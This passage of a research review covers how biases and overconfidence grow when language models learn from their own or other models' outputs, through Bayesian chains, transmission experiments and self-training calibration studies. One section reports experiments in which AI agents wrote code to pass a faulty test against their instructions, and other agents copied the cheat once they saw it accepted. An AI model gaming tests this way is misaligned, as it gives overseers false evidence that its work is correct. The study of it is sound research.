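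The proposition assumes maximisers, and it is stronger than what Griffiths and Kalish found for them. In the two-style case with q at 0.8, maximisers never settle. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that each batch is large enough to represent the hypothesis behind it well. But a large batch also weakens the prior's influence. If each learner in the two-style case saw 20 examples, a hedged learner's successor would also be hedged 99.7 per cent of the time, and the hedged style would typically survive for hundreds of generations. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that large batches slow the process. Real training often uses thousands of examples, so the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its speed.

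A simulation with idealised Bayesian learners shows the effect of the interaction phase. The learners name four objects (a blue circle, a blue box, a red circle and a red box), and their prior favours naming systems with short descriptions. The shortest system gives all four objects the same name, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Without an interaction phase, this system takes over. When the learners also have to identify objects from their names, a systematic one takes over instead, with one symbol for colour and another for shape. The system that spreads is the one the prior favours most among those that work for the task.

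Ren and colleagues then tested language models on ACRE (Abstract Causal Reasoning), a task about which objects turn on a light. With five objects, each marked "on", "off" or "undetermined", there are 243 possible rules. A model saw a few combinations of objects with the state of the light, stated a rule, and used it to produce new combinations. The next generation saw only these new combinations. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B, which learned only within the prompt, without any change to their weights.

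To control the prior, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added sentences such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. They varied the sentence's wording and position to create six levels of bias towards marking the screen "off". Over the generations, the models' probabilities concentrated on fewer rules, and did so faster at lower temperatures. Consistent with the theory, the probability of "off" generally rose faster when the bias was stronger, and it rose more readily when the examples gave weaker evidence. With the weaker evidence, it approached 1 at five of the six bias levels.

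Another test started from eight examples that fitted more than one rule, including an intended rule with the screen "off". Some chains had no interaction phase. In others, the model checked its own rule against the original examples, or an external program checked it. The table gives the share of chains whose final rule fitted all eight examples and marked the screen "off".

| Model | No check | Model checks itself | Program checks |
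|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | not usable | 30% |

Without a check, the bias often survived even when the rules failed to explain some of the original examples. Claude 3 Haiku's final rules marked the screen "off" in 90 per cent of chains, but explained an average of only 6.4 of the eight original examples. The program's check raised that average to 7.5 and left the bias at 90 per cent. Mixtral fits the theory poorly because, without a check, it marked the screen "off" in only 20 per cent of chains, less often than if it had chosen among the three labels at random.

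In another experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms based on its own previous ones. Ren and colleagues expected it to favour acronyms that are common words. These made up 94 per cent of the final round when 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, but only 44 per cent when 2 were. When the researchers fed back only uncommon acronyms, the final share of common words was between 22 and 50 per cent, depending on the starting acronyms.

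The researchers warn that a filter for one property can still let others grow. For example, if a developer keeps only solutions with the right final answer, the filter won't stop an overconfident style from spreading among them.

### Estimating a model's prior

To predict which way a chain will move, researchers need to know the learner's prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, use a chain to measure it. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. If GPT-4 samples from its posterior, its predictions should eventually follow its prior for human lifespans. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each topic they studied.

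One topic was how strongly a protein causes or prevents the expression of a gene. The chains settled within seven or eight steps on a distribution similar to the one earlier researchers had found for people. Zhu and Griffiths checked the result by using it to predict a separate set of GPT-4's causal judgements. For proteins that cause expression, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that prevent it, the correlations were 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The elicited priors therefore contain some information about GPT-4's judgements, but the check supports them only modestly.

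In the coin-flip chains, GPT-4 was given the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and its prediction set the probability of heads for the next 10 flips. After 12 steps, most chains were close to all heads or all tails. If this distribution is read as GPT-4's prior, it puts most of the probability on coins that almost always land on the same side. Earlier experiments with people produced a similar distribution.

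### Do language models sample or maximise?

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a different explanation for the coin flips. A model with no prior might repeat the proportion it sees, predicting 70 heads in 100 after seeing 7 in 10. The chain would then drift until it stuck at all heads or all tails, and a chain that started at 70 per cent heads would end at all heads 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who assumed the model was sampling would wrongly infer a prior from this outcome.

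A chain of samplers eventually gives the same results wherever it starts, so Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different proportions of heads and checking whether the results differ. They tested six models, all at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting proportion and closely matched the formula for a model that repeats the proportion it observes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended with predictions centred on 50 per cent heads wherever they started, while Llama 3.1 70B consistently ended with low proportions of heads. When Cui and Yu repeated the lifespan task at the same temperature, no model's results depended on the starting point, so GPT-4o mini behaved differently on the two tasks.

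GPT-4o's chains ended at almost 100 per cent heads from every starting point, although the model had no evident belief that coins always land heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads. A chain could therefore leave all tails but never all heads, so every chain eventually reached all heads. A very weak bias had produced an extreme result, much as it does for maximisers with weak evidence.

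Samplers forget where they began, but so do the maximisers in the two-style example, which end at 100 or 50 per cent when the prior is 60. Forgetting the start therefore doesn't prove that a learner samples. The test can identify a learner that merely repeats its data, but it can't reliably separate samplers from maximisers that have a prior, which is the distinction that matters most for predicting amplification.

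### Do the learners share a prior?

Both main results assume that each learner starts from the same prior. Guo and colleagues ensured this by training a fresh copy of the same base model in every generation, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Developers who retrain a released model on its own answers usually continue from the latest version instead. The original bias then enters only once, at the start, and each round's training becomes part of the next round's prior.

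The calculation that shows the prior reproducing itself also shows that a Bayesian learner trained on faithful samples of its own output has, on average, the same beliefs afterwards as before. In the two-style example, such a learner would gradually become certain of one style, ending up assertive in 60 per cent of runs and hedged in 40 per cent. Pure drift would give the same odds, so retraining would not by itself favour the assertive style.

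When learners have different priors, the outcome is harder to predict. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports earlier work by Navarro and colleagues in which chains of mixed learners came to express the stronger biases, though indirectly. Language models from different developers may still have similar biases, because they learn from much of the same text. Ren and colleagues found that biases kept growing when GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 learned from each other, and they suggest that a shared tendency is enough for this to happen.

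### From prompts to trained weights

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned from examples in a prompt. Ren and colleagues argue that training the weights should work similarly, because almost every training method makes the model more likely to produce its training examples, which favours whatever hypothesis would have produced them. They concede that training usually stops before the model has fully learned its data, so it doesn't strictly follow Bayes' rule.

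The usual way of training neural networks does not necessarily make models exaggerate their biases, even though Griffiths and Kalish note that it can be interpreted as maximising. The hypothesis being chosen is a complete set of weights, and a single set can represent a 60–40 mixture of styles. A developer could therefore find the best possible weights and still get a model that answers assertively 60 per cent of the time. How the developer generates and selects the next generation's training text then determines whether that text contains the mixture or only the favoured style.

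In one experiment that updated model weights, Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-2-7B on preference pairs made from its own responses, with another language model judging which response was more helpful. The responses grew longer each round and became much longer than those produced by a standard method without repeated self-training. When the researchers instructed the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the responses remained helpful, but a much stricter demand for brevity made them less helpful. The experiment shows that a developer can steer such a loop, but it is weak evidence for the influence of the learner's prior, because judges often favour long answers and their selections could have caused the growth.

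Guo and colleagues give a more direct test, because some of their chains used no filter. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. In the chain that started from ordinary text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In the chain that started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended with similar scores, as we would expect if the models shared a prior, although general deterioration of the text could also have lowered both.

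The rise and fall is harder to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' account, in which a bias keeps growing. Guo and colleagues suggest that training a model's weights can briefly make language more systematic before the prior dominates. Discarding text at random made little difference to the final score, while keeping the text that another model rated best held it at 0.48. This agrees with the role Ren and colleagues give to the interaction phase. But Guo and colleagues claim only a structural resemblance between iterated learning and training a model's weights, and do not establish when such training would approximate Bayesian sampling.

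## What do chains of language models drift towards?

The Bayesian theory predicts that a chain of learners will move towards a prior they share, but not what that prior contains. One way to find out is to pass texts from model to model and record what changes. Researchers took this method from cultural evolution, the study of why some stories, customs and techniques spread while others disappear.

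That field has two main traditions. One focuses on how people choose what to copy, and the other on how they change it as they pass it on. Training on generated text involves both processes. A developer can correct a bad choice of examples with a better filter, but filtering may not help much if the model changes every example in the same way.

### Choosing what to copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Much of the later work in this tradition studies transmission biases, which are tendencies to adopt some variants rather than others. The term "bias" is neutral and includes a preference for tools that work better. *Context congruence* describes the three kinds that Boyd and Richerson distinguished. A content bias favours a variant for its own qualities, such as usefulness. A model-based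 bias favours it because of who uses it, and a frequency-based bias favours it because it is common or rare.

*Formalising prestige bias* defines conformity, a frequency-based bias, as copying the most common variant disproportionately often, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. Suppose 60 per cent of a village uses one word for a dish and the rest use another. If newcomers adopt the majority word 60 per cent of the time, they are not conforming, and only drift will change the word's share. If they adopt it 69 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of sampling at half the normal temperature, it will eventually replace the other word.

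All three biases have counterparts in how training data is prepared. A judge that scores friendly answers higher applies a content bias. Majority voting and low-temperature sampling resemble conformity, because they make the most common answer even more common. Taking answers from the most capable teacher resembles a bias towards prestigious people. Olmo 3's preference data is an extreme case, because the larger model wrote every chosen answer.

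In practice, choosing by source and choosing by content overlap. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, points out that people decide whom to trust partly by what they already know about the subject, so a choice of source is also a choice of content. Similarly, when a developer labels the answers in a preference pair by their source, the student model can learn only from their content.

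### Changing what is passed on

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people seldom copy exactly. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, use baby names and Cinderella to contrast copying with reconstruction. Parents pick a name already in use and leave it unchanged. People who tell Cinderella reconstruct the story, each in different words, and the pumpkin coach may survive because it is easy to remember.

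*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who takes notes in a lecture and corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. When many people make similar changes, their versions converge from different starting points on the same form, called an attractor.

An attractor can spread without being any easier to copy than its rivals. Claidière and colleagues imagine a community with two pronunciations of "data", "dar-ta" and "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each use of "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each use of "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". So "day-ta" grows from 0.1 per cent of uses to a stable 86 per cent within 40 steps.

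Researchers disagree about how widely to apply the term. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) distinguishes four ways they have used it. Claidière and colleagues treat selection among variants as a special case of attraction, while Acerbi and Mesoudi recommend a narrower sense that covers only reconstruction. The narrower sense is more useful for studying training because it separates the effects of filters from those of models.

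In a training pipeline, a model transforms text whenever it writes. It may rephrase a web page, solve a problem in its own style or, after training, answer differently from the examples it learned from. Morin compares attraction to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. After enough copies of copies, the page is black, and the machine then reproduces it perfectly. Likewise, a model whose habits stay the same over further rounds of self-training may have reached an attractor, so stability late in a chain is poor evidence that the model copies faithfully.

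### Separating selection from transformation

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, separate the two processes with the Price equation, which biologists use to analyse evolutionary change:

w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

Here x is the trait of interest, w is how much each item contributes to the next generation, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures transformation.

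In an earlier example, a teacher wrongly agreed with the user in 20 of 100 answers. A filter kept those 20 and half of the rest, and the student then wrongly agreed 30 per cent of the time. Let x be 1 for an answer that wrongly agrees and 0 otherwise. Let w be the probability that the filter keeps the answer, which is 1 for the agreeing answers and 0.5 for the others, or 0.6 on average. The covariance of w and x is 0.08, and dividing it by the average w of 0.6 gives a rise of about 13 percentage points from selection. The last term is −0.02, and the same division gives a fall of about 3 points from transformation. The net rise from teacher to student is 10 points.

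This calculation requires measuring the filtered data as well as both models. When only the overall trend is known, the cause is much harder to identify. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) simulated a population in which everyone has a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. In each round, newcomers copied either the person with the highest value or someone at random, then altered the value slightly. The population moved towards 100 when newcomers copied the person with the highest value, and also when they copied at random but their alterations tended upwards.

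Selection worked faster in larger populations, which offered more variants to choose from, while the speed of transformation did not depend on population size.

A developer could run a similar test by changing the number of answers a model writes for each prompt. Suppose 20 per cent of its answers wrongly agree with the user, and a judge picks one of these whenever there is one. With one answer per prompt, 20 per cent of the selected data will wrongly agree. With four answers the share rises to 59 per cent, and with 16 it reaches 97 per cent. If the agreement instead comes from the way the model rewrites text, and nothing selects among the versions, writing more of them should not change the share.

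Mesoudi also notes that most experiments with chains of people can detect only transformation, because each participant receives a single version and can't choose between alternatives. The same is true of the best-known experiments with language models.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models, as players pass a whispered message along a line. Each chain used one of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3) and began with one of 20 human-written texts. The model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The output then went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps in all. Perez and colleagues call these steps generations, although they did no training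 between steps. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, or 1,800 in total.

At every step, they measured four properties of the text: its length, how positive it was, how toxic it was (meaning rude or disrespectful), and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand it. To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

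final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1 and I is 0, texts on average keep their original values. If s is 0, the predicted final value doesn't depend on the starting value. Applying the formula repeatedly predicts where longer chains would end up. If s is between −1 and 1, the values converge on I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. They define its strength as 1 − s.

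For example, suppose the property is length in characters, I is 300 and s is 0.25. A 1,000-character text would be 550 characters long after one chain, about 438 after a second and about 409 after a third, approaching an attractor at 400 with a strength of 0.75.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell almost to zero. Length depended more on the model. Chains of GPT-3.5 or the smaller Llama 3 produced shorter texts on average, while chains of Mixtral or GPT-4o mini produced longer ones.

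A model's first output could also be a poor predictor of how its chain would change. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Texts can still end up very different from one another when an attractor is strong, because strength measures only how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value. For both Llama 3 models, the final positivity scores had two peaks, one high and one low. A single line cannot represent two attractors, so it may place the attractor between the peaks, where few texts lie.

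When there are two attractors, even weak selection can determine the outcome. Henrich and Boyd imagine people who see the Moon as partly a conscious being and partly a rock. These mixed views are hard to grasp, so each learner adopts a version closer to one of the extremes. In their simulation, every act of learning halved the distance to the nearer extreme, while people with the rock view were only 5 per cent more likely to be copied than people with the conscious-being view. The mixed views soon disappeared, and the slight preference then gradually made the rock view dominant, although chance could reverse the result in small populations. If a model's own rewriting produced two styles, a judge with a slight preference could similarly determine which one became dominant.

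### What summaries keep

Some kinds of content also survive retelling better than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used material from five earlier studies of people. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten each text and then shorten its own summary, for three steps in all, and ran five chains per study.

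ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept negative details about 12 percentage points more often than positive ones. The advantage was about 32 points for social information over other details and 52 points for warnings of danger over the other statements about a product, but only about 6 points for details that fitted gender stereotypes.

ChatGPT selected which details to keep and also changed the ones it kept. One story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, without making clear whether he was helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively, as people had.

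Most of the change happened in the first summary, and later versions were fairly stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce these biases. But summarising mainly removes material, and they suggest that instructions to elaborate might produce more change at later steps. This fits the stronger effects that Perez and colleagues found for open-ended instructions.

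### From retelling to training

These experiments show how models change text, but none of them trained a model on that text. Part of the result still applies to training, because if a developer has a model summarise or rephrase documents for a training set, those documents will contain the changes that the model tends to make. The changes are likely to be larger if the model writes new material from a short prompt, because that task is more open-ended.

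Where a 50-step chain ends up is less informative about training. In the telephone game, the same fixed model transforms one text repeatedly. A model in training learns from thousands of texts at once and usually writes the next batch in response to new prompts. Training also changes how the model transforms text, so it can move the attractor. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after training to follow instructions, the trained versions settled on shorter texts that were harder to read, and their pull towards low toxicity was stronger.

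Guo and colleagues did include retraining in their ten-generation experiments, with 50,000 generated passages in each generation. They derived five predictions from the theory of iterated learning and report that all five held. The table gives the results without a filter for Llama 2, one of the two models they tested. Compositionality is the extent to which sentences with similar meanings share a grammatical structure.

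| Prediction | Result over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare forms disappear before common ones | Variety fell to 32% of its starting level among the rarest quarter of sentence constructions, and to 88% among the commonest |
| Word forms become more regular | Regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, 0.48 to 0.70 in German and 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before basic grammar | Constructions such as rhetorical questions lasted 4.2 generations on average, basic ones 8.7 |
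| Compositionality rises and then falls | 0.41 at the start, 0.47 in generation 3, 0.31 in generation 10 |
| Vocabulary narrows | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Simpler explanations than iterated learning could account for some of these results. Sampling error alone would remove rare forms first. Guo and colleagues also generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each step, which would favour common forms regardless of what the models found easy to learn. They argue that the order and rate of the losses are stronger evidence, because both closely followed a pattern that other researchers had found in people.

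The vocabulary result is harder to interpret. The Zipf exponent measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common words to the rarest. Guo and colleagues take a lower exponent as a sign of narrowing, but by itself a lower exponent means that the remaining words are used more evenly.

They consider compositionality the only decisive test, because ordinary model collapse would predict a steady decline with no initial rise. The rise could instead come from early training removing irregular noise from human text. The chain that started from artificially regular text was meant to rule this out, and compositionality also rose there before falling. That rise was very small, though, so the control supports their explanation less strongly than the main result does.

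Guo and colleagues explain the pattern by two pressures from Ren and colleagues' naming simulation, where a language has to be easy to learn and has to convey distinct meanings. Training on unfiltered text supplies only the first pressure. To add the second, Guo and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

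This scoring filter largely sustained compositionality, while discarding passages at random did not, so the benefit must have come from which passages the larger model selected. Even with the filter, compositionality declined slightly after peaking at 0.51 in the fifth generation. The filter also slowed the loss of irregular forms. English regularity ended at 0.71, compared with 0.87 without a filter.

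A judge from a different model family gave a similar result. Both judges brought in information from outside the chain, so the experiment does not show that a model could protect its own language by scoring its own passages.

Guo and colleagues also measured features of language rather than reasoning habits. Admissions of uncertainty might be similarly fragile to rhetorical questions, because the use of both depends heavily on context, but they did not test this. They also did not measure overconfidence, sycophancy or checking.

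### Cheating without training

A habit can also pass between models through what they read while working, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

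Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked each program accepted or rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may demonstrate a method that works. There is evidence for both. When there was no cheat to copy, telling agents that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who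 then saw them still cheated.

A single accepted cheat, without a majority to conform to, raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and three raised it to 100. For the older gpt-4.1, one cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent, and three raised it to 94. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The effect depended heavily on what remained in the agent's context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat being accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents without any accepted labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.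 On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Training could make such a habit last longer, because it changes the weights that every later conversation uses. If a test is faulty, a pipeline that keeps only programs that pass their tests would also select for cheating, because it would discard every correct solution to that problem. But a filter that catches a cheat removes it from the training data, whereas rejected cheats stayed visible in the shared record. Vaid did not train any models on the agents' work, and leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would have a lasting effect.

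## Does training on its own answers make a model overconfident?

Guo and colleagues retrained models for ten generations but did not measure how confident the models became. Sumit and colleagues measured this in a shorter chain. After five rounds of training on its own answers, their model was about as accurate as before, but more confident than its accuracy justified. The likely causes of this overconfidence are choices about how to sample and repeat the training text, which developers can change.

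### Five rounds of self-training

The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each round, the model gave short answers to the same 3,000 general-knowledge questions, and the researchers then trained it on all of its answers, right or wrong. They ran the full series of rounds three times with different random seeds.

They tested every version of the model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training set. They first calibrated the starting model by fitting a temperature, then kept that temperature for the later versions. They call any new gap between confidence and accuracy calibration drift, and a positive drift means overconfidence. To keep the test fair, they fitted the temperature on one half of the questions and measured drift on the other half, then swapped the halves.

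| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | about 0 | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The changes in accuracy and AUROC are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers is harder to dismiss as chance. Of the 120 answers in that fifth, 16 were wrong before training and an average of 24 were wrong afterwards. Average precision, a measure of discrimination that gives most weight to the most confident answers, fell in all three runs. The model still ranked its answers about as well overall, but its most confident answers, which a cautious user would rely on, had become less trustworthy.

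An earlier version of the model wrote the training data, and both versions answered the same test questions, so this is amplification of overconfidence in the strict sense, though a modest amount. Fitting a new temperature after the fifth round lowered the expected calibration error only from 0.090 to 0.089. Two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family ended with similar errors (0.086 and 0.088) under the old temperature.

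### Why faithful samples should not make a model surer

It seems natural that a model would grow surer of its answers by practising them. On average, though, a model that trains on faithful samples of its own output has no reason to change. When a model trains on an answer y, the update moves its parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more likely. The average update, over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, is

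Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y) divided by p(y). The result is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70 per cent and answer B 30 per cent. Training on A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.3, which is 1 minus A's probability. Training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The model draws A seven times in ten, so on average the increases (0.7 × 0.3) and decreases (0.3 × 0.7) cancel out.

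The argument applies to the average update at the model's current parameters. A particular batch may contain too many As or too many Bs, and the training software also adds noise. The argument therefore rules out a systematic trend but not random change, much like the earlier result that a Bayesian learner's beliefs stay the same on average when it learns from its own faithful samples. If a model becomes steadily surer, something in the procedure must be biasing the updates.

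### Cutting off unlikely words and repeating answers

Sumit and colleagues identify two ways in which their standard loop upset the balance between updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it. One was top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95, which the software used when the model wrote its answers. At each step, this method keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. If one token already has a probability of 96 per cent, the model always writes it, and every update raises its probability further. Sampling from the model's full distribution would sometimes produce an alternative, and training on that alternative would sharply lower the likelier token's probability.

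This effect reinforces itself, because a more confident model assigns more tokens a probability above the limit. A single token had a probability above 95 per cent at 73 per cent of the steps at the start, and at 90 per cent of the steps after five rounds.

The loop also trained on each answer twice per round. The first pass moves the model towards the answers it happened to draw, and the second moves it further towards the same answers, when a fresh sample might have pulled it back. Imagine 100 questions on which a model is split 70–30 between A and B. It will write A for about 70 of them and B for about 30. If training continued until the model reproduced every answer perfectly, it would still choose A about 70 per cent of the time, but it would be certain on all 100 questions. This is drift with a batch of one answer per question, and chance decides which answer the model becomes certain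 of.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed each feature in turn and measured the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads probability over possible tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. In the standard loop, entropy fell 60 per cent over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
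| Two passes, top-p limit (standard) | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, no limit | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p limit | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p limit | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, no limit | 100.3% | 1 |

One pass over all the answers takes as many training steps as two passes over half of them, but preserves more entropy. So repeating answers lowers entropy by more than the extra training steps alone would. With both features removed, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, but this was only tested in a single run.

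The explanation works less well for confidence on the multiple-choice test. The run with flat entropy ended 7.3 percentage points underconfident on that test, and the half-data chains showed almost no calibration drift even though their own answers lost a good deal of entropy. How a model answers a different kind of question can evidently change even when the text it writes doesn't change on average. The experiment clearly shows why the model's own answers became more uniform, but it is less clear how much of its overconfidence elsewhere came from the same source.

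### What the remedies change

Many researchers who study model collapse regard overconfidence as part of the problem. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that models overproduce text to which they assign high probability, and that training on this text makes them even more confident. They found that a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, gave higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text, while the original version showed no such gap.

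Their main remedy, truncated cross-entropy, leaves a token out of the training objective if the model already gives it a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. They tested it over six stages, in each of which the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. With truncated cross-entropy, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The tests covered factual recall, grammar and reasoning, but not calibration. In each stage, the researchers also made ten passes over the data and kept the best version, so repetition may have caused some of the overconfidence that the remedy reduced.

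Sumit and colleagues tested this remedy and several others in their own loop. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its predictions spread out. Focal loss, which Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also studied, multiplies the training signal from each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. With γ at 2, a token at 90 per cent gets a weight of 0.01 and a token at 50 per cent gets 0.25, so training concentrates on tokens the model predicts less confidently. Another variant trains on two untruncated answers to each question. The last variant in the table replaces half of the model's answers with reference answers from the question sets. This is a version of the standard defence against collapse, which is to mix in real data.

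| Method (three runs each) | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +4.9 points | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| Half the answers, two passes | −0.3 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| One pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two answers per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
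| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

None of these methods changed accuracy much. One pass, truncated cross-entropy, and the entropy bonus kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy, but none clearly improved AUROC. Focal loss and two answers per question improved AUROC but made the model underconfident.

Training on the reference answers pushed the model furthest into underconfidence. Measured from a calibrated start, it left the model's average confidence 19 points below its accuracy, even though it lowered raw calibration error by 0.072 over five rounds. A system that passes uncertain answers to a person for checking would then pass on far too many.

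Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while shifting the emphasis to tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. Reference answers and focal loss both shift the emphasis to unsure tokens, and nothing in the method stops the shift at the right point. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with a bell curve. A well-chosen threshold slowed the loss of spread from one generation to the next, but with a slightly lower threshold the spread could grow without limit.

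Overshooting matters less if a developer can correct the temperature afterwards, and Sumit and colleagues found a way to do this without the correct answers. In each round, they chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions match that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one method, this gave a calibration error within 0.010 of the one from fitting the temperature to the correct answers. After this correction, the model trained with focal loss had a calibration error of 0.094, close to the standard loop's 0.090. It still had better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699.

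These gains in discrimination are still tentative. The researchers compared many methods with three runs each and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. They also could not show that focal loss does better than training on less data. If the benefit comes mostly from learning less of the generated text, a developer who needs the model to learn from that text may lose the benefit.

### Keeping only the confident answers

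A developer could instead let the model discard the answers it is unsure of. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that filtering by the model's internal confidence can keep errors within bounds, even if all the data is synthetic and nobody checks it from outside. Without such filtering, errors in their theory grow exponentially when models train repeatedly on generated data without enough real data.

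Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model kept only the more confident half of its answers in each round. The filtered model ended with a drift of +4.6 points, compared with −0.3 for the control chains, which kept a random half and trained for the same number of steps. It also lost entropy faster, retaining 83.0 per cent per round compared with 88.1 per cent for the controls. The researchers ran the filtered version only once, so they call the result a warning.

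The warning is consistent with the proof by Fu and colleagues, which bounds a model's errors. A model can stay within that bound while becoming too sure of its wrong answers. Their filter uses the original model, which never changes, to score several candidate answers to each prompt, whereas in the simple version the latest model scores its own answers and drops whole questions it was unsure about. Any unjustified gain in confidence then affects which data the model chooses for the next round. A fixed scorer avoids this feedback, but any mistakes it makes stay the same in every round.

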